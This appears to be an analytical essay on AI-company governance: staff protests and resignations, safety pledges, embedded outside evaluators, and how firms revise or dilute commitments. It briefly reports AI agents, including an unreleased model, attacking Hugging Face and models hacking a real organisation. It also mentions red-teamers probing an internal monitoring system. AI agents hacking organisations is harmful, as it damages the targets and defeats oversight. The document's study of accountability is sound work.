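| Jan Leike, May 2024 | More attention and resources for safety | One, though several colleagues left around then | OpenAI dissolved his team within days and restated its computing pledge in August | Senators' questions and the row over exit agreements |
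| Caitlin Kalinowski, March 2026 | More deliberation over military uses | One | No known change | OpenAI had amended the contract five days earlier |
| Google's classified contract, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | About 600, later about 1,000 | Google signed within hours | Rivals had already accepted similar terms |
| *Pacing the Frontier* petition, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | 1,386 by a later count | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within about a day | Executives had signed it too |
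| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Stop racing towards superintelligence | One, though others publicly agreed | Amodei and Altman made new pledges four days later | The Hugging Face breach and faster AI progress |

### Google in 2018 and 2026

Project Maven used AI to help Pentagon analysts identify objects in drone footage. Google won its part of the work in September 2017, and the press revealed it the following March. Google employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to cancel the contract and "enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

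On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract", she added, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019, so the protesters prevented a renewal but didn't get the existing contract cancelled. The decision still cost Google potential revenue. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) describes the decision as a response to the internal protest, which seems right, though more than 700 academics had also written to object.

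Staff had less success with their demand for a policy. That June, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it did not give up military work. It removed those promises in February 2025.

Google's staff tried again on 27 April 2026, when more than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of the signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon a few hours later. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions.

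Conditions at Google had changed in the eight years since staff protested over Maven. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that Google had closed its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

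Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had argued his case inside the company about as well as anyone could. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and specialists in military and surveillance law praised it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner (2026), *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, junior staff gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. Turner learned from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed the deal.

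Turner had also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave. He guesses that Dean never did, because he would have expected such a threat to win at least one binding restriction, but nobody can check this. Artvoice's *Jeff Dean Leaves Google After 27 Years To Launch An AI Startup* reports that Dean did leave in August, on friendly terms, for a start-up in which Google is investing.

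Turner resigned on 9 June. A Google director also left over the military contracts that month, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. No public account suggests that Google changed the contract in response to any of these departures.

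### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday night nearly all the staff had signed a letter demanding that every director resign and that the board reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The signatories said they might otherwise join a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). That offer made the threat believable and removed most of the risk of signing.

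Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Investors had also wanted Altman back, and some were exploring legal action. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft would not oppose his return. But the directors might have held out against the investors if nearly all the staff had not threatened to leave.

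No other staff action in the table worked as fast or as completely as the employees' letter, which overturned a decision by the board, the only body with formal authority over the chief executive. The employees had some good reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, and the letter accused the directors of telling executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", as quoted by DailyAI. The directors may have been right about that, since their legal duty was to the mission. But most of the signers could not have known about the safety approvals that Altman had misreported to directors. Sutskever, who had written the memo accusing Altman of lying, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. A long list of signatures is therefore good evidence of what staff want, but not of whether the executive deserves their support.

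### How shares affect loyalty

AI developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in vested shares and has another $3 million still to vest. If she resigns in protest, she loses the $3 million. If she stays and her protest delays a product and the company's value falls by a fifth, she loses $1 million. She gains nothing financially from being right about the risk, and the executive who wants to launch is also trying to make her shares worth more. She may sincerely believe the executive's plan is best for the world, but neither she nor anyone else can easily tell how much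 the money affects that belief. It is similarly hard to tell how much money influenced the people who signed in 2023.

Money can also make dissent easier, because an employee who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to quit. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic went public in November 2026, so more of its staff may soon be in that position. But they will also be able to see from the daily share price how much bad news about safety costs them.

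### Three resignations

When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists him among a dozen people or groups who left OpenAI or Anthropic with public warnings. His departure was one of the more useful ones because he revealed his team's shortage of computing power, which outsiders could not have discovered themselves. Reporters and senators then took up OpenAI's 20% computing pledge.

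OpenAI restated the pledge, but there is no evidence that safety research got more chips as a result. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so the field kept his skills, but OpenAI no longer had anyone of his standing to press for the computing power it had promised his team.

Kalinowski resigned on 7 March 2026 after 16 months leading OpenAI's hardware and robotics work. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI repeated its red lines and said it would keep discussing the issues with employees and others, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The contract was amended before she resigned, so the earlier backlash is a much better explanation for the amendment. More than 1,000 current and former OpenAI and Google workers had signed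 a letter against the Pentagon's demands, Futurism's *Open Season* reported. Customers also protested, and removals of the ChatGPT app reportedly rose by 295%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026).

Altman had already admitted to rushing the deal, so Kalinowski told the public little new. But her resignation showed that a senior person who still praised Altman and supported military work thought the haste was serious enough to leave over. OpenAI also lost its most experienced hardware leader. Executives notice that kind of loss, but some of them might be relieved to see a persistent safety reviewer go, much as the railway managers didn't mind losing their most demanding customers.

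Coxon's resignation got far more attention. It almost certainly happened on 8 September 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) and in El Observador. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* gives the date as 9 September in one paragraph and as Tuesday, which was the 8th, in another.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to safety research only a week before he left. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" but disclosed no new incident. He quit two months before his equity was due to vest, which made it hard to accuse him of protecting his own interests.

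The most informative response to Coxon's resignation came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His agreement is useful evidence because he is one of the people responsible for Anthropic's safety work, while Coxon, a pretraining researcher, might have been wrong about the state of that work. Hubinger might never have written this so bluntly if Coxon hadn't resigned.

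Amodei and Altman made their September pledges four days after Coxon's posts, but the two reasons Amodei gave were the Hugging Face breach and AI's growing ability to improve itself. That week Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case of its models hacking a real organisation, and Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of OpenAI, as WVIA reported. Coxon probably influenced the timing of the pledges more than their content.

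### The petition to pace the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, or any company to do anything. This modest wording helps explain why so many people could sign, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Anthropic publicly supported it the same day, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

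The number of signatures depends on the date of the count. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on the first day, counted 1,134, of which 267 were anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, counted 1,386, including herself, in a post that thezvi quotes. The organisers don't appear to have announced a final total.

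Wang guessed that the open letter's signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. A first-day tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) was lower, at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% across the three. Even if all 1,386 signers worked at those companies, the share would be only about 5%. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include people in sales and administration, so the proportion of researchers who signed is probably higher.

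Chief executives and chief scientists were among the signers, so the petition is poor evidence that staff can make management act against its wishes. The signers also haven't yet received the tools they asked for. The White House Accord, signed two months later, sets up no way to slow development. The petition may be more useful inside the companies. An OpenAI reviewer who wants more time before a launch can remind Chen that he signed a statement about AI advancing faster than people's ability to control it.

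### Whether pressure works better than review

AI developers have changed course through internal review as well as after protest. Google gave up Maven after a petition, and OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days of a public backlash over a gap on commercial data that no known internal review had caught. But OpenAI's board committee has also formally delayed two models, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, without anyone having to threaten to resign.

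Famous cases make staff protest look more effective than it is. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter against military contracts. The public didn't learn of it until *Time* reported it that August, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Other protests have probably failed without outsiders hearing of them. Internal review tends to look less effective than it is, because a lawyer who removes a reckless sentence from a draft gives journalists nothing to report.

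Protest also depends on a subject that thousands of people can understand and care about. Autonomous weapons are such a subject, but nobody will organise a walkout because biology testers got four days when they needed eight. Colleagues also usually don't hear about a contract until the executive has signed it or is about to. Formal review is therefore the only realistic way to deal with most commitments. Protest is better kept for the rare case in which an executive overrides reviewers on something that much of the staff would refuse to help with. Even then it is unreliable, as the Google case of 2026 shows, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to defend the executive.

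Protesters have a better chance of getting more than words if they demand an action they can check. A demand such as "Don't renew the contract in March" has a date, and employees on the project will know whether the work stopped. A statement of principles is much easier for the company to grant and easier to withdraw. The Maven protesters got Google to drop the contract renewal and publish a statement of principles, but only dropping the renewal cost Google any revenue.

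### When to resign

Resigning informs the public if the person knows something outsiders can't otherwise learn, can lawfully talk about it, and has an audience that can act on it. Leike met these conditions reasonably well. So did the security and privacy chiefs who left Twitter in 2022, because the Federal Trade Commission was already watching the company.

Resigning politely, without raising concerns, usually does no more than leave the post empty. When Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, she thanked Altman and said she wanted time for her own exploration. The public didn't hear her sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute until May 2026. She may have had good personal or legal reasons for saying nothing earlier, but her resignation didn't warn the directors or anyone else.

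Turner questions whether staff gain influence by staying. His colleagues told themselves that they could steer Google from within, but he asks when their influence would ever produce a binding restriction if it couldn't produce one in the Pentagon contract. Insiders may have prevented something worse without outsiders ever knowing. Turner concedes this is possible, though he thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

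A reviewer can guard against deceiving themselves by writing down, before the next dispute, what they expect to change by staying and by what date. If nothing has changed by then, they should take the objection to the board committee, if they haven't already, and find out who would inherit their work. Leaving does less harm if the successor has the same access and more patience. If the company plans to abolish the post, the reviewer should tell the committee that too, while still employed there.

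## Checking whether an announced commitment is carried out

A company can fail to keep a promise without anyone overriding a reviewer or resigning. The executive might move on to other things, nobody might be sure who is responsible for the promise, and months later the company might announce something smaller under a similar name. The September 2026 pledges to host embedded evaluators are a useful case to follow because two rival companies promised nearly the same thing on the same day, and both have since published what they are doing about it.

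### What Amodei and Altman promised

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Checking adherence was central to his plan for slowing AI development, since no company will hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

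Amodei also said evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", The Business Times reported. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent, that the commitment took effect immediately, and that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

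Altman's promise to "do the same" naturally reads as accepting these details too, including the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules. OpenAI could reply that he agreed only to the general idea.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced different terms for each of its four assessors on 16 November, and thezvi quotes many of those terms. A cell reads "not reported" where press accounts of the agreement do not settle the point.

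| | September promise | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Systems | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Model versions and records from one large training run | Selected models, alignment tests and safety-case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
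| Contact with staff | Like an employee's | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| Internal messages | Like an employee's | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Publication | No editorial control by the company | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential material | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings |
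| Checks whether OpenAI follows its own rules | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The publication terms matter as much as the access. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, and the logs fall outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

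Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public has good reason to want those results, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the agreed work is "less expansive". A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

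Apollo Research wrote on 1 October that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that six weeks later Apollo accepted a four-month pilot, limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and called it an ambitious first step.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote on X that Altman's September post was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni's account, in which auditors were haggling over access, dates from the week he left OpenAI, around the start of October. If he is right, the terms under discussion had fallen well short of the promise within about three weeks. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, and Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing it. But thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and thought all four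 assessors were good choices, also concluded that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots."

OpenAI replies that this is a first phase, with longer engagements to follow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. Having six Apollo researchers work inside the company for four months is a big improvement on the access outsiders had before. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach got two days on site at first and six days in total. In October METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had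 found new weaknesses in it.

A first phase is normally followed by others, but OpenAI has given no public date by which any evaluator will have the same access as an employee. The most concrete next step is Transluce's planned return in 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information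 with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised, and much closer than anything OpenAI has agreed to. METR's remit includes Anthropic's practices, so it can at least ask whether the company follows its own rules. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, and architecture is the largest gap. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect it, but a change in architecture can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, as The Information reported about OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator who can't look at the design might notice such a change only through its effects.

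Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should hold this role while doing other significant business with the same developer. Anthropic concedes that the standards for funding evaluators are unsettled. Accenture may do careful work, but someone who reads that "Anthropic has appointed embedded evaluators" could easily assume that they all have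 METR's access and independence.

Anthropic also bargained over terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said Anthropic had only recently become more open. In December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had given the full access it promised, mainly because both have intellectual property to hide.

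Anthropic may have wanted this more than OpenAI did. But Amodei had also worked out what the promise involved, including the laptops, before he made it. Anyone at Anthropic could check whether METR had laptops, whereas OpenAI's staff first had to decide what Altman meant.

### A commitment register

A commitment register lists each of a company's public promises with the name of the person answerable for it. Someone at OpenAI should have had an answer when Balesni asked why auditors were still negotiating over access.

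An entry for Altman's pledge might have looked like this on Monday 14 September. Everything after the first row is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | Altman on X, 12 September: "we will do the same", replying to Amodei's call for "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators |
| Owner | The head of safety systems, by name |
| Deadline | None announced. Proposed: first evaluators at work by 31 October |
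| Evidence of completion | A signed agreement with no end date; an account list showing the permissions of an internal risk reviewer; a published report on whether OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework* |
| Known obstacles | Trade secrets in Slack; legally privileged files; no agreed rule on who can remove material from a report |
| Who may approve a change | The Safety and Security Committee |

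The register should record the executive's exact words because paraphrases gradually depart from the original meaning, as they did with the 20% compute pledge. If the executive gave no deadline, the owner should propose one within a week and ask the executive to agree to it.

The evidence should be something a sceptic could inspect. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that it had set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, as it had promised the previous October. It probably had, but a register would cite the council's membership and the dates it met.

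The owner of a commitment shouldn't be the person who marks it as kept. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, decides whether the response to each of its safety recommendations is acceptable, so an airline or agency can't close its own case. At an AI developer, internal audit could judge whether commitments have been kept and send the list of overdue entries to the board committee every quarter.

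On 16 November the auditor would have had to give Altman's pledge a status, and "partly kept" would have been fair. The committee would have been more useful a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's negotiators started to discuss terms without Slack or an open-ended stay, because they would have needed its approval to narrow the promise. The committee might well have approved, since some of the obstacles are real, but the directors would then have known about the change and OpenAI would have had a reason ready to publish.

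Some in-house lawyers will advise against keeping a register, because plaintiffs could use a dated list of promises that the company knew it was breaking. A register might also lead executives to make fewer promises, including good ones. And if staff enter every podcast remark, few people will read it. The company could limit the register to the kinds of commitment that its intake rules already cover, and publish the wording, deadline and status of each entry while keeping the obstacles private.

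### Changing a promise

Some commitments should change. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that critics should worry less about the lack of rigour in early safety frameworks and more about how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they had left open. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, so it does well on the first measure, but each revision is also a chance to drop a commitment.

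Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before it had fully defined ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and the current policy had no detailed version of them.

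Anthropic disclosed the change, but readers had to work to find it. Anthropic didn't flag it in the main version history and discussed it only in a linked PDF showing the edits.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had required it to protect its model weights against theft by most of its own employees. The revised standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered staff who had or could get access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, drew attention to the edit and said that Anthropic considered it minor.

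Stopping a thief who has legitimate access is very hard, and the original standard may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic narrowed it just before first having to meet it, which is a problem because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or weakened the standard so that it could comply.

Version 3, published in February 2026, went much further. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to holding back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. In exchange, the company promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it is leading the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe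 is significant.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would determine the pace of development. It also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies can't achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best state hackers, without government help. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and is married to its president, worked on the new version and defended it publicly.

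Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list of complaints included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and the dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that caused alarm.

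Anthropic's argument about competitors is a respectable reason never to have made the promise, but a weaker reason for dropping it. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and people joined the company, invested in it and praised it partly because it had said it would stop. Still, Anthropic announced and explained the change itself, which gave Calvin and Painter something specific to object to.

### Diluting a promise through definitions

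A company can also change what a promise covers without changing its wording. In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report, explaining that the release was "experimental", and published one about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI was arguably right, because it already had more capable models. But in both cases the company itself decided which models its promise covered.

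Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which raises the question of what counts as dramatic. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the report as her colleagues' work, compared it with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the March 2025 version of the policy, too much acceleration would have required new security protections before release.

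Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would produce its own report on where it stood against the policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did this study under an earlier arrangement, separate from the September pledge, but the study illustrates why a company shouldn't be the only one to interpret its own definitions.

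Publishing two policies can have a similar effect. Calvin complains that, alongside its main policy, Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. California's law obliges Anthropic to follow the framework, so if the ambitious promises are left out of it, breaking them may have no legal consequence.

A change is open if people who relied on the old promise hear about it from the company, with the reason, before it makes a difference. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy meets that test reasonably well. The security edit of May 2025 barely does, and OpenAI's November announcement, which presented the agreements as support for the White House Accord, does not. OpenAI could have met it in three sentences:

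> On 12 September we promised outside evaluators employee-like access. We are starting with four narrower assessments because we have not worked out how to protect our trade secrets. By 31 March we will grant the full access or explain why we won't.

A company could add a rule to its safety framework that no weaker standard applies to a model already in testing unless the board committee agrees. Some corrections will then arrive one model late, but that delay seems worth accepting to remove the suspicion that the company lowered the standard so the model would pass.

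### Scoring companies from outside

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani carried out the most systematic check of earlier promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had signed, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

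A company could score zero there and still protect its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail and could get no credit for what they kept private. A company can also score well by publishing a policy it doesn't follow. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, so some of the low scorers may never have built a model that the promises covered. OpenAI's first place doesn't show whether it kept the 20% compute pledge, which was not one of the eight commitments.

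The Future of Life Institute's safety index relies more on judgment. Its panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices generally, and in 2025 it gave no company more than a C+. The panel can consider things a rubric would miss, but a poor grade may mean either that a company broke a promise or that it never made one. In September 2026, *Not For Private Gain* made a narrower assessment of whether OpenAI had complied with its restructuring agreements. It too had to rely on public information, and some of its conclusions are requests for OpenAI to disclose more.

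Outsiders can most easily check a commitment when it has a deadline. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and the final version appeared in August. Anyone could tell from the dates that it was late, but judging whether xAI then followed the framework would have required a rubric, an expert panel and access inside the company.
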